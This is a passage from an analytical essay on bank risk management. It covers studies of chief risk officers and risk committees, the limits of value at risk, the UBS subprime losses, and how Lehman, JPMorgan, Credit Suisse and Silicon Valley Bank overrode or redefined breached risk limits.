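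A bank's attitude to risk can also change, for instance if a bad year leads it to cut its risks and promote its CRO at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that affects the index but should have no separate effect on later risk. They used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. A higher index was still associated with lower tail risk, but the estimates were significant only at the 10 per cent level. The method also assumes that banks of similar size had nothing else in common that affected their later risk, which is doubtful because regulation and the prospect of a government rescue also depend on size.

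Another method, which allows for past tail risk to influence the current index, estimated a much larger effect: a one-standard-deviation increase in the index would cut the average bank's tail risk by about 58 per cent. It is hard to believe that rank, pay and committee meetings could have so large an effect, so the method looks unreliable.

It is also unclear which part of the risk function matters. Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with two measures, the CRO's relative pay and the quality of board oversight. During the crisis, banks with higher relative CRO pay had higher profits, while banks with better board oversight had fewer bad loans, higher share returns and, less clearly, lower tail risk. Over the full period, comparisons between banks linked CRO pay weakly to lower tail risk and showed no link for board oversight. Neither measure had a significant effect when each bank was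 compared with itself over time.

### Does it matter whom the CRO reports to?

A CRO who reports to the board may find it easier to oppose a risk that the chief executive wants to take. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested whether the reporting line made a difference.

The study's main sample of 372 US banks includes many small ones, and the median bank had assets of only $1.3 billion. Between July 2007 and December 2008, the average bank's shares lost 38 per cent. About one bank in eight had a CRO on its executive board, and 8 per cent had a dedicated risk committee. Neither was significantly associated with share returns.

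Aebi and colleagues had information on reporting lines for 85 mostly larger banks. The CRO reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that returns over the 18 months were 24 percentage points higher where the CRO reported to the board and 28 points lower where the CRO reported to the chief executive. Both estimates are relative to the other 72 banks, most of which had no CRO on the executive board.

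These differences are large, but they come from only 13 banks. If one of the seven banks had done 70 points better for reasons unrelated to its CRO, the group's average would be 10 points higher. The model also has 16 explanatory variables for only 85 banks. Aebi and colleagues got similar results when they used return on equity, extended the period to March 2009 or controlled for performance in the 1998 crisis. But these checks use mostly the same few banks, so they cannot show whether the pattern would appear elsewhere.

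Selection is a problem here too, because a board that insists on hearing directly from its CRO probably pays more attention to risk in other ways. Aebi and colleagues used data from 2006, so the crisis could not have caused the reporting lines, but they acknowledge that they had no valid instrument to correct for unmeasured differences between the banks. There are also exceptions, such as Goldman Sachs, whose head of risk reported to the finance chief.

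The results for risk committees are more complicated. After accounting for the number of meetings, the study found that having a committee was associated with returns 31 percentage points lower, but each meeting a year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. Banks whose committees met four times a year would therefore be expected to have returns about 12 points lower than banks without a committee, and those whose committees met eight times, about 8 points higher. The break-even point is between six and seven meetings a year. Only about 20 of the 85 banks had a risk committee, so these numbers are very uncertain, but they suggest that a committee's existence is weak evidence of how well it works.

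The two studies also conflict over financial expertise. Ellul and Yerramilli treat an experienced director on the risk committee as a sign of strength. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more current or former bankers and insurers on the whole board tended to have lower returns during the crisis, although the link was significant in only some of their models. They cite Minton and co-authors (2010), who similarly found that financially expert boards took more risk before the crisis. Financial experts may be better at recognising dangerous positions but also more comfortable taking them.

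### What happened when the law required them

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, let researchers study banks that adopted risk committees and chief risk officers because the law required it. The act and the rules under it required listed bank holding companies with assets of at least $10 billion to have a separate board risk committee. The committee had to meet at least quarterly and include an independent director as chair and at least one expert in risk management. Banks with assets of at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The deadlines were in 2015. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.

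*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) used these rules to estimate how a risk committee and a CRO affect bank risk, and found no evidence that either changed it. An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), describes the method in detail.

The difference-in-differences analysis covered banks above the threshold. It compared those that did not yet comply with the law in 2010 to those that already did. In the 2019 version, 14 banks had to set up or change a committee and 38 did not. For the CRO requirement, the two groups had only 4 and 19 banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted someone as a CRO only if their title included the word "risk", a stricter definition than Ellul and Yerramilli's.

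Share-price volatility fell after 2010 in all the groups, and slightly more at the banks that already had a committee or CRO. The difference was not significant for committees. For CROs, after adjusting for other influences, daily volatility at the four affected banks rose relative to the comparison group by about 23 per cent of the typical level.

This is weak evidence that CROs make banks riskier, because the banks that already had a committee or CRO had seen larger rises in volatility during the crisis. Their volatility therefore had further to fall afterwards, which breaks the parallel trends assumption and makes risk at the newly complying banks appear to rise. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the apparent increase was no longer significant.

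The later version extends the data to 2018 and reports 120 specifications, or variations of the analysis, using five measures of risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, a summary by the same authors on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that 3 per cent of these showed a statistically significant fall in risk and 14 per cent a significant rise. Some results would be significant by chance even if the rules had no effect. The table compares the reported results with the number expected by chance at different significance levels.

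| Result | Reported | Expected by chance, 5% level | Expected by chance, 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant fall in risk | 3% (about 4) | 2.5% (3) | 5% (6) |
| Significant rise in risk | 14% (about 17) | 2.5% (3) | 5% (6) |

The number of falls is what chance alone would produce. The number of rises is well above that, which would be very unlikely if the 120 results were independent. But the results are not independent, because they reuse the same small group of banks. If one of the four banks that had to appoint a CRO happened to have a bad year, that could raise many of the estimates at once. The results therefore give no sign that the mandates reduced risk, and only weak evidence that they increased it.

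Balasubramanyan and colleagues also used regression discontinuity to compare banks on either side of the $10 billion line, and found no significant difference in risk. Dodd-Frank's cap on debit-card fees and some of its stress tests also began at $10 billion, so even a clear jump in risk there would have been hard to attribute to risk committees. The researchers could not run the same test for CROs because there were too few suitable banks. In the paper's 2019 version, only two had assets between $30 billion and $50 billion, and one had between $50 billion and $70 billion.

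The study might also miss a real benefit for other reasons. The comparison banks had to follow the new law too. If they responded by improving their existing committees, their risk would also fall, and the comparison would understate the effect. Other parts of Dodd-Frank, such as stress tests, may also have affected the two groups differently.

The change at the affected banks may also have been small. *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2023) treats the same rule as a requirement that banks separate their audit and risk committees. Where an audit committee already oversaw risk, the rule moved that work to another committee, possibly with some of the same directors. With only 14 banks affected, a study could easily miss a 5 or 10 per cent fall in risk.

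### Authority, culture or compliance on paper

These studies contradict each other less than they seem to. A bank that appointed a CRO to satisfy Dodd-Frank could still score low on Ellul and Yerramilli's index if it paid the CRO poorly and its risk committee rarely met. Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe their findings as complementing Ellul and Yerramilli's, and suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a risk committee or a CRO.

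One explanation for all the results is that a risk manager's authority matters more than the title, which may not matter at all. Ellul and Yerramilli give the example of David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who warned senior managers about the dangers of subprime loans but could not stop them from buying more. They also cite Keys and co-authors (2009), who found that mortgage lenders had lower default rates when the risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay. This finding supports the same explanation using loan defaults instead of share prices, but the lenders chose how much to pay their risk managers, so lenders that were already more careful may have paid them more.

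The Dodd-Frank results are a weak test of this explanation. The rules required CROs to report directly to the board's risk committee, which should have added to their authority. But only four banks in the 2019 version had to appoint a CRO, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from company filings whether CROs reported as the rules required.

Alternatively, a bank's culture may determine both its risks and the standing of its CRO. This explanation fits the main results at least as well. It explains why banks with strong risk functions did better in the crisis, why the banks that did badly in 1998 did not change much, and why the link weakens when researchers compare a bank with itself over time. It would also explain why the mandates had no visible effect, since a law requiring a bank to appoint someone cannot make its executives cautious. Aebi and colleagues also found persistence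 among the 248 banks in their sample that existed in 1998, as those whose shares fell most in that year's crisis tended to do worse in 2007–08.

However, none of these studies measured culture directly, so it can be made to fit many different results. A cautious culture can also include the habit of listening to the CRO, so the CRO's authority may be one of the ways that culture reduces risk. To separate the effects of culture and authority, researchers would need an outside event that gave some CROs more power without changing anything else about their banks. Dodd-Frank came closest, but it affected too few banks.

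Banks may also have complied only on paper. The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in a bank's annual filing to shareholders in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that the mandates did not explain this rise, and suggest that it could be for show or could reflect real attention to risk. They also report that Hines and Peters (2015) studied financial companies that voluntarily set up risk committees between 1994 and 2008, and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic. If so, decoupling also happens at companies that are not under legal pressure.

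Balasubramanyan and colleagues doubt that closely supervised banks could get away with a chief risk officer (CRO) or risk committee that had no power. But supervision does not guarantee that a bank even has a CRO. Silicon Valley Bank had none for much of the year before it failed in 2023. These studies also do not record whether the new committees changed any decisions.

*Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary from LeBow College of Business, suggests that the banks that would benefit from a committee or CRO may have adopted them before the law required them. The mandates would then have affected mainly the banks with the least to gain, which could explain the lack of an average effect. This is plausible because Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at banks with less capital, more derivatives trading and chief executives whose pay rewarded volatility.

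Alternatively, better oversight may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more. A bank that trusts its CRO to catch problems may take bigger positions. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a CRO between 1995 and 2010. Pernell and co-authors attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible then feel freer to take liberties. Derivatives can reduce risk as well as add to it, so greater use of them does not prove that a bank became more dangerous.

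There is little reason to expect that appointing a CRO or setting up a committee will by itself reduce serious failures. A CRO with real authority may help, but the evidence comes from banks that chose to grant that authority. Board oversight practices may also help, but the evidence for them has the same limitation. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after regulators raised their standards, finds that banks performed better when the board adopted practices for setting the bank's risk appetite, and that these practices are also associated with tail risk. However, the banks that adopted them most fully may already have intended to take less risk.

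## Measuring risk before the 2008 crisis

Before the financial crisis, large banks measured trading risk mainly with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. At the Swiss bank UBS, VaR gave almost no warning of $42.8 billion in write-downs, far more than at most of its competitors. Supervisors found that firms that also assessed their positions in other ways tended to lose less, but they already knew which firms had done well when they compared them.

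### From positions to a single figure

If a bank's one-day VaR at 99 per cent confidence is $100 million, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing more than $100 million on the next trading day, provided the estimate is right. A common way to estimate VaR is to apply past price changes to today's portfolio:

1. List everything the bank's traders hold.
2. Take the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days, and calculate what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of those days.
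3. Rank the 500 results. The worst 1 per cent are five days, so the VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss.

VaR depends heavily on which days are in the sample. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a study of eleven large firms by regulators from five countries, compared VaR based on the turbulent prices of 2007 with VaR based on earlier, calmer prices. The newer data raised VaR by 30 to 80 per cent at most firms and, at the extreme, at least tripled it. A bank can also lower its VaR by changing the model, as JPMorgan did for one portfolio in 2012.

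VaR also depends on how closely different positions move together. If results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average near zero, two desks with VaRs of V₁ and V₂ have this combined VaR:

√(V₁² + V₂² + 2ρV₁V₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two desks' results. If each desk has a VaR of $71 million, their combined VaR is about $100 million when their results are unrelated (ρ = 0) and $142 million when they always rise and fall together (ρ = 1). Correlations tend to rise in a crisis, so a bank that estimates them in calm years expects more protection from diversification than it will get.

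Banks check a VaR model by counting the days on which they lose more than the model's figure. In a year of 250 trading days, a correct 99 per cent model should produce about 2.5 of these exceedances. Stulz (2008) reports in *Risk Management Failures* that UBS had none in 2006 and 29 in 2007. Even a correct 95 per cent model would normally produce only 12 or 13. Regulators still use the count. After UBS took over Credit Suisse, it had three exceedances in one quarter on positions it had inherited, and two more would have raised its capital requirement, according to *UBS logs three VAR breaches on legacy Credit Suisse positions*.

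### The losses that VaR leaves out

Counting exceedances does not show how large they are. The two invented portfolios below have the same VaR, and each loses more than that amount on ten days out of 1,000.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss on the 990 better days | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loss on each of nine bad days | $110 million | $110 million |
| Loss on the worst day | $160 million | $10 billion |
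| 99% VaR | $100 million | $100 million |
| Average loss on the ten worst days | $115 million | $1,099 million |

The last row shows the expected shortfall, a measure of tail risk. It is almost ten times higher for portfolio B, and a loss on that portfolio could destroy the bank. Stulz gives a similar example of a firm with a VaR of $100 million. Its losses exceed the VaR on one day in 100, and on that day it loses $10 billion. The firm's risk management would score as excellent on every standard test based on counting exceedances.

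A trader can build a portfolio like B by selling insurance against an unlikely disaster. The premiums come in every day, and if the chance of a payout on any given day is one in 1,000, the insurance adds almost nothing to a 99 per cent VaR. Traders usually share in the profits they make but do not pay back losses, so, as Stulz notes, they can raise their expected pay by taking risks the bank doesn't monitor.

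A one-day VaR also assumes that the bank can sell or hedge its positions within about a day. If buyers disappear, the bank may have to hold its positions for months and lose many times its daily VaR. Stulz therefore recommends that banks supplement VaR with scenarios of how a crisis might unfold over months or years, even if they think a crisis is very unlikely.

### When is a loss a failure of risk management?

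Banks with large losses did not necessarily have bad risk management. Stulz illustrates this with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that lost more than 70 per cent of its capital in August and September 1998. If its managers had correctly calculated a 99 per cent chance of gaining 25 per cent over the year and a 1 per cent chance of losing 70 per cent, the expected return would have been 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 × 70 = 24.05 per cent, which most investors would consider excellent. If the fund then lost 70 per cent through bad luck, its risk managers would have made no mistake, because they had measured the risk correctly and the fund's managers had chosen to take it.

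Stulz lists six ways in which risk management can fail.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Mismeasuring a known risk | A fund puts the chance of a 70 per cent loss at 1 per cent when it is really 25 per cent |
| Leaving a risk out | Funds with Russian bonds hedged against a fall in the rouble through Russian banks, many of which collapsed when Russia defaulted |
| Not communicating risks to top managers | Reports arrive late, or are too complicated to understand |
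| Not monitoring risks | A derivative's exposure to interest rates reverses during the day, and nobody notices |
| Not managing risks | A firm has no plan for reducing its positions quickly |
| Using the wrong measure | A firm relies on one-day VaR for assets that take months to sell |

If the true chance of the 70 per cent loss had been 25 per cent, LTCM's expected return would have been only 1.25 per cent. Stulz goes too far in saying that the loss is no evidence of which probability was right because it happened only once. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 funds put the risk of such a loss at 1 per cent when it is really 25 per cent, and the other 900 correctly put it at 1 per cent. In a typical year, 25 of the first group and 9 of the second would lose 70 per cent, so about three-quarters of the funds with such a loss would have misjudged the risk. A large loss doesn't prove that risk management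 failed, but it is a good reason to look for a mistake.

Stulz also judges decisions by whether they were good for shareholders. A bank could measure a risk perfectly, decide that it was worth taking and then collapse, at great cost to creditors and taxpayers. By Stulz's definition its risk management would have worked, but the collapse would still be a serious failure. Accurate measurement makes such failures less likely only if someone is willing to turn down risks that are too large.

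### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion

UBS explained its losses in a report to shareholders in April 2008. That September, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's conclusions "in all relevant aspects". The commission's investigation relied partly on UBS's own inquiry, which the bank's general counsel and internal auditors had prepared with help from outside firms, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The commission admitted that supervisors had also missed the danger.

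The largest losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank bundles securities, in this case mostly backed by US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), and divides the bundle into slices that take losses in order. The junior slices take the first losses, so they pay the most interest. The last slice to take losses, called "super-senior", pays very little. Rating agencies gave super-senior slices their top rating, AAA, and the banks considered them virtually risk-free.

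Super-senior slices were hard to sell because they paid little interest, so UBS kept those from the CDOs it created. It also bought $20.8 billion of them from other firms, according to the shareholder report quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. By the time the crisis began, UBS held about $50 billion. The bank's trading desks could borrow internally at low rates, regardless of how they used the money, and earned the small difference between those rates and the interest on the CDOs. Because the margin was so small, the strategy was worthwhile only if the position was huge. A margin of 0.2 percentage points earns only $2 million a year on $1 billion, but $100 million on $50 billion.

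UBS bought protection for many of these holdings, but typically for only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses. Statistical analysis of past price movements suggested that this was enough, and the desk considered the positions fully hedged. UBS wrote down its super-senior CDOs by $21.7 billion, or about 43 per cent of the $50 billion. For other holdings, UBS bought protection from specialist bond insurers. But these insurers had covered many similar CDOs, so they became less able to pay just as UBS's holdings lost value.

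Past prices were a poor guide because house prices had never fallen while so many of these securities existed. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that the bank's VaR and stress tests used data from five years of growth. The AAA rating also encouraged analysts to treat CDOs like AAA corporate bonds, although the two behave very differently when conditions worsen.

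The invented example below shows why. The CDO holds securities that each absorb losses between 5 and 8 per cent of a mortgage pool. The super-senior slice loses money only after the CDO has lost 40 per cent of its value. All the pools lose the same percentage.

| Losses on the mortgages | Loss on the whole CDO | Loss on the super-senior slice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | 33% | 0% |
| 7% | 67% | 44% |
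| 8% | 100% | 100% |

A slice of a mortgage-backed security that absorbs losses between 6 and 8 per cent of the mortgage pool loses nothing while losses stay below 6 per cent, but is worthless once they reach 8 per cent. A value-at-risk (VaR) model that uses only data from when losses were below 6 per cent would put the slice's risk at close to zero.

UBS's models assigned its super-senior CDOs almost no VaR, so these positions did not appear in key risk reports. Senior managers received only net figures, which left out any position that the bank considered hedged, even if the hedge covered just 2 per cent of it. In February 2007, staff tried to add up the bank's subprime holdings, but according to the shareholder report, quoted by Stulz, their materials did not effectively include the super-senior positions. In August 2007, UBS turned out to have CHF 173.8 billion of positions exposed to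 losses in the US mortgage market and CHF 66.1 billion of positions that would gain if that market fell.

### Who could have seen the total?

Several groups at UBS understood part of the bank's subprime risk, but nobody understood all of it. The CDO desk knew what it held. The bank's research analysts published plenty of evidence that subprime mortgages were getting worse, although they did not expect this to affect AAA securities. After an in-house hedge fund lost money on subprime investments, internal auditors told a group risk committee that AAA slices of CDOs could lose their protection suddenly. The committee asked for a "Deep Dive" into whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived only after the crisis had begun.

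UBS approved CDO transactions one at a time, a process that did not require anyone to limit the total. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the approval process for some hedges began only after the bank held the CDOs, which made approval something of a "fait accompli". In March 2007, the group risk committee also rejected a request for hard limits on the size of the balance sheet.

The commission found no evidence that risk staff had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it. The traders and managers who built up the positions trusted the bank's risk controls to protect them. UBS lent to its trading desks on equal terms partly because it believed those controls were sensitive enough to catch excessive risks. It added super-senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007, and managers considered asking for higher risk limits to hold more. The risk framework was ineffective, and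 confidence in it helped the exposure grow.

Years earlier, one of the bank's risk decisions had also increased its exposure to US mortgages. Varma points out in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* that UBS's credit risk staff downgraded Japan in 2002–03. The unit managing the bank's cash reserves had to reduce its Japanese holdings and started buying US asset-backed securities, many backed by mortgages. UBS expected to be able to sell these within a month, but later wrote them down by $1.99 billion.

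### The firms that lost less

The Senior Supervisors Group found that some firms recognised the growing risks and reduced them, some recognised the risks but accepted them, and others did not recognise them in time. It did not name the firms or say how many were in each category.

The firms that did better usually had VaR models too, but they relied on them less. Many also looked at the total size of their positions, before and after subtracting hedges, and varied the assumptions in their models as markets changed. Some did their own valuations of CDOs instead of relying on credit ratings. When they were unsure of a price, they might sell a small part of a holding to find out what buyers would pay. They also shared information between departments. At some firms, rising defaults in the consumer lending business led managers to hold fewer mortgage securities elsewhere.

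Spotting the risks early mattered because protection was still fairly cheap in 2006. Some firms identified the main risks by the middle of that year, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge. By the second quarter of 2007, hedging had become very expensive.

Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a bank that acted early. In December 2006, its mortgage business lost money on ten days in a row. The losses were small, but David Viniar, the finance chief, called a meeting of traders and risk managers to go through the bank's positions. They decided to cut the bank's exposure to mortgages, or to "get closer to home", as Viniar put it in *The New York Times* in January 2009. During 2007, Goldman went further and bet that mortgage securities would fall.

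### Better measurement or willingness to act?

Measurement was part of the problem at UBS. Senior managers could not decide whether to keep a $50 billion position if their reports left it out. Across the industry, the few firms that had their own valuation models for super-senior slices before the third quarter of 2007 generally avoided large unexpected write-downs.

But the measurements that helped were often simple. Goldman acted on a run of small daily losses. UBS could have found its total exposure by adding up the face value of its positions, without modeling mortgage defaults. It did not, partly because its managers did not question the models and ratings that made the positions look safe. UBS blamed its market risk staff for not sufficiently "challenging" the CDO desk, according to Lanka Business Online.

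Managers also ignored warnings that did reach them, and better models would have done little where managers were going to dismiss the results. By the first half of 2007, senior managers at nearly all eleven firms were discussing the changes in markets and risks, yet some of the firms kept adding to their positions until that summer. At several firms, risk managers struggled to get executives to take severe stress tests seriously, and the larger the assumed shock, the less plausible executives found it. UBS had likewise rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

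The evidence therefore suggests that the better firms differed less in the quality of their VaR models than in whether managers questioned the models and acted early on what they learned. It is not conclusive, because firms that wanted to control their risks probably also invested more in measuring them. But some firms understood the risks and accepted them, which shows that measurement alone was not enough.

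Hindsight makes the comparison less reliable. The supervisors interviewed managers in November 2007, when everyone knew which firms had lost the most. A manager who sold mortgages in 2006 and avoided a loss looks disciplined, but would have looked timid if house prices had kept rising. With only eleven firms and dozens of practices to compare, some practices would match the results by chance. The statistical studies of CROs partly avoid these problems by using data from before the crisis, but they do not examine how banks measured their risks. The supervisors also observed that executives at some of the better firms had experience in capital markets, which seems at odds with the finding by Aebi and colleagues that banks with more financial experts on their boards tended to do worse.

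The supervisors called their assessment interim because it covered results only up to the end of 2007. All eleven firms could still raise enough money to operate then. In 2008 the main danger became that firms would be unable to do so, and the group's follow-up report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, concentrated on it. Days after Lehman Brothers failed, even Goldman, which had avoided the worst of the mortgage losses, became a bank holding company, which secured its access to loans from the Federal Reserve. It received $10 billion from the US government the following month.

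## Risk limits and what happens when they are breached

A risk limit can prevent a loss only if someone acts when the bank exceeds it. At Lehman Brothers, JPMorgan Chase, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank, staff reported exposures above the bank's own limits, and managers mostly left the exposures in place, raised the limits or changed how they measured the risk. These banks are known for their large losses, so they may not be typical. Data from trading desks at large banks suggest that traders usually stay well inside their limits and cut their positions as they get close to a limit.

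### From a limit to a decision

Suppose a bank lets its bond desk have a value at risk (VaR) of up to $50 million. Every evening the risk department calculates the desk's VaR and compares it with the limit. One evening the VaR is $60 million. The risk department reports the breach to the desk's managers and, if it is large enough, to the bank's executives. Someone then has to decide whether to reduce the risk by telling the desk to sell bonds until its VaR is below $50 million, or to accept the risk by allowing a VaR of $60 million for two weeks as an exception or raising the limit to $70 million.

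Managers can also do nothing, or they can adopt a new model that puts the VaR of the same bonds at $40 million. If the old model was wrong, replacing it is sensible. But the breach disappears from the reports whether the new model is better or worse, so a bank's breach record can improve while its risk stays the same.

A desk can breach its VaR limit without making any trades, because VaR rises roughly in line with the volatility of prices. If volatility doubles, a VaR of $30 million will rise to about $60 million.

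### Lehman Brothers, 2006–08

Lehman measured its "risk appetite", the amount it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. It set a limit for the whole firm and a smaller one for each business, and checked its risk against these limits every day. It told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the firm-wide limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances", but most Lehman staff understood that senior managers could waive or raise it.

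At the end of 2006, Lehman raised the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion so that it could invest more of its own money in commercial property, private equity and loans for company takeovers. Its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had argued for $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion. A change in the formula accounted for several hundred million dollars of the increase. The board heard about the increase in January 2007 and supported the strategy.

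Lehman also had a limit on the size of any single deal, which had forced it to turn down or share some large takeover loans. In late 2006 its executives decided to stop enforcing this limit. They overruled Antoncic, from the risk staff, and Alex Kirk, who ran the business that made the loans. By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals above the limit, according to *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (Valukas, 2010). The bankruptcy court had appointed Anton Valukas as examiner to investigate the collapse, and his team interviewed more than 250 people.

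Lehman's largest investment was in Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings. It committed to the deal in May 2007, although it was clear that this would take the firm over its risk limit. Risk managers left Archstone out of the daily risk figure for almost three months because their first estimates of its risk varied too much to trust. When they added it in August, senior managers learned that the firm had been over its limit for some time. In September Lehman raised the limit to $3.5 billion, but by October its risk was over $4.2 billion, more than 20 per cent above that limit. Lehman ended the breach around the end of the year by raising the limit to $4 billion. Its measured risk must also have fallen a little, since October's figure was above $4 billion.

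Lehman's measurement of its risk was also flawed, although Valukas concludes that its models calculated the risk accurately and that managers chose to disregard them. Lehman omitted Archstone from its measurements for three months, and its stress tests, which estimated its losses in a crisis, left out commercial property and private equity. Until late 2007 the tests also left out takeover loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made, apparently by mistake. In 2008 staff ran experimental tests that included the missing property and private equity investments, but nobody showed the results to senior managers. One test showed a loss of $9.4 billion, including $7.4 billion from those investments, and another showed a loss of $13.4 billion, including $10.9 billion from them.

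Lehman therefore detected that it was exceeding its own risk limits, but its managers overrode them. It also did not know how much it could lose in a crisis, because it did not test the investments that carried most of the risk.

One internal warning got a quicker response. On 30 July 2007, staff projected that Lehman would be $11.4 billion short of long-term funding by the end of September, when its policy required a surplus of at least $2 billion. Within days, three executives stopped new takeover loans and commercial property deals for the rest of the quarter. Ian Lowitt, one of the three, had written to a colleague earlier that month that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits". But the market for takeover loans collapsed at about the same time, so Lehman might have stopped lending anyway.

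Lehman might have failed even if it had obeyed its limits. It failed in September 2008 because it ran out of cash, and Valukas says there was no single cause. But he also says Lehman would not have bought Archstone if it had kept to its limits, and that Archstone was one of the investments that put the firm "on or over the brink".

### JPMorgan's chief investment office, 2012

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies seem to repay their debts. The portfolio lost $6.2 billion in 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). The main official account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), named after the traders' nickname, the "London Whale".

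In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the office over its VaR limit of $95 million. At the end of the month, JPMorgan switched to a new VaR model that roughly halved the measured risk. The switch ended the breach and allowed the traders to keep adding to their positions. In April the bank reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million.

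VaR was one of several risk limits, and the office broke them 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*. That is about four breaches per trading day, but one large position can break several limits at once and stay over them for weeks, so the number of separate decisions to ignore a breach was much smaller. The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses* reports that traders constrained by a risk model pushed for a new one instead of changing their trades. Executives as senior as Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved the changes in how the bank measured its risk.

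The traders also hid part of their losses by changing how they valued their positions. In a bank spreadsheet from March, the year's losses were $161 million under the new method and $593 million under the old one. On 10 April the office estimated that it had lost $6 million that day, and 90 minutes later it raised the estimate to $400 million.

Breaches of JPMorgan's risk limits gave warning of the danger while most of the losses were still avoidable, and managers overrode the limits. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also received the breach reports, but its officials told the Senate that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier.

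### Credit Suisse and Archegos, 2020–21

Archegos was a private firm that managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang. It used swaps to bet heavily on shares in a few companies. Under these contracts, Credit Suisse paid Archegos if the shares rose, and Archegos paid Credit Suisse if they fell. The bank bought the shares to cover its side of the contracts and held collateral from Archegos, known as margin. If the shares fell and Archegos could not pay, the bank would be left with shares worth less than it had paid for them and only the margin to cover the difference.

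Credit Suisse monitored this danger with two measures. "Potential exposure" estimated how much the bank might lose if a client defaulted, and "scenario exposure" estimated the loss in a specified market shock. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK regulator, the bank's rules required the credit risk department to approve in advance any trade that would take a client over its potential exposure limit.

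Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) reports that in August 2020 the bank put its potential exposure to Archegos at $530 million, more than 26 times its $20 million limit. Scenario exposure had passed $600 million in mid-July, above its limit of about $250 million, and reached $828 million a week later. It then stayed above the limit almost every week until Archegos defaulted in March 2021.

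Earlier in 2020, losses at Archegos had given Credit Suisse the right to end the swaps, but the bank didn't use it. Risk managers asked the business that dealt with Archegos whether it was happy with the amount of margin, and it said yes. This left the decision to the people who earned fees from the client. Shortly before Archegos collapsed, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to it, according to BNN Bloomberg.

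Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the board. In its report, published by Credit Suisse (2021), the firm describes "large, persistent limit breaches" and says that the business was focused on short-term profits. The bank later dismissed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a bank detecting a danger and failing to act on it. The measurements were not very good, since the loss was about ten times the potential exposure calculated in August 2020, partly because Archegos later added to its positions. But even the calculated exposure was far enough above the limit to justify demanding more margin or reducing the swaps.

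### Silicon Valley Bank, 2022–23

Silicon Valley Bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. One of its limits applied to the estimated effect of higher rates on its "economic value of equity", the value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure found that the bank had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank ended a breach by assuming that depositors would leave their money in for longer.

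An invented example shows how a bank can end a breach by changing an assumption. The bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. If interest rates rise by two percentage points, the bonds lose $10 billion. But low-interest deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and the longer they stay, the larger the benefit. If the bank assumes that deposits stay for three years on average, the benefit is roughly 90 × 0.02 × 3 = $5.4 billion, so its equity falls by $4.6 billion, or 46 per cent. If it assumes four years, the benefit is $7.2 billion and its equity falls by only 28 per cent. If the limit is a 30 per cent fall, changing the assumption from three years to four ends the breach without the bank selling any bonds. If all the depositors leave at once, the bank gets no benefit and loses all its equity.

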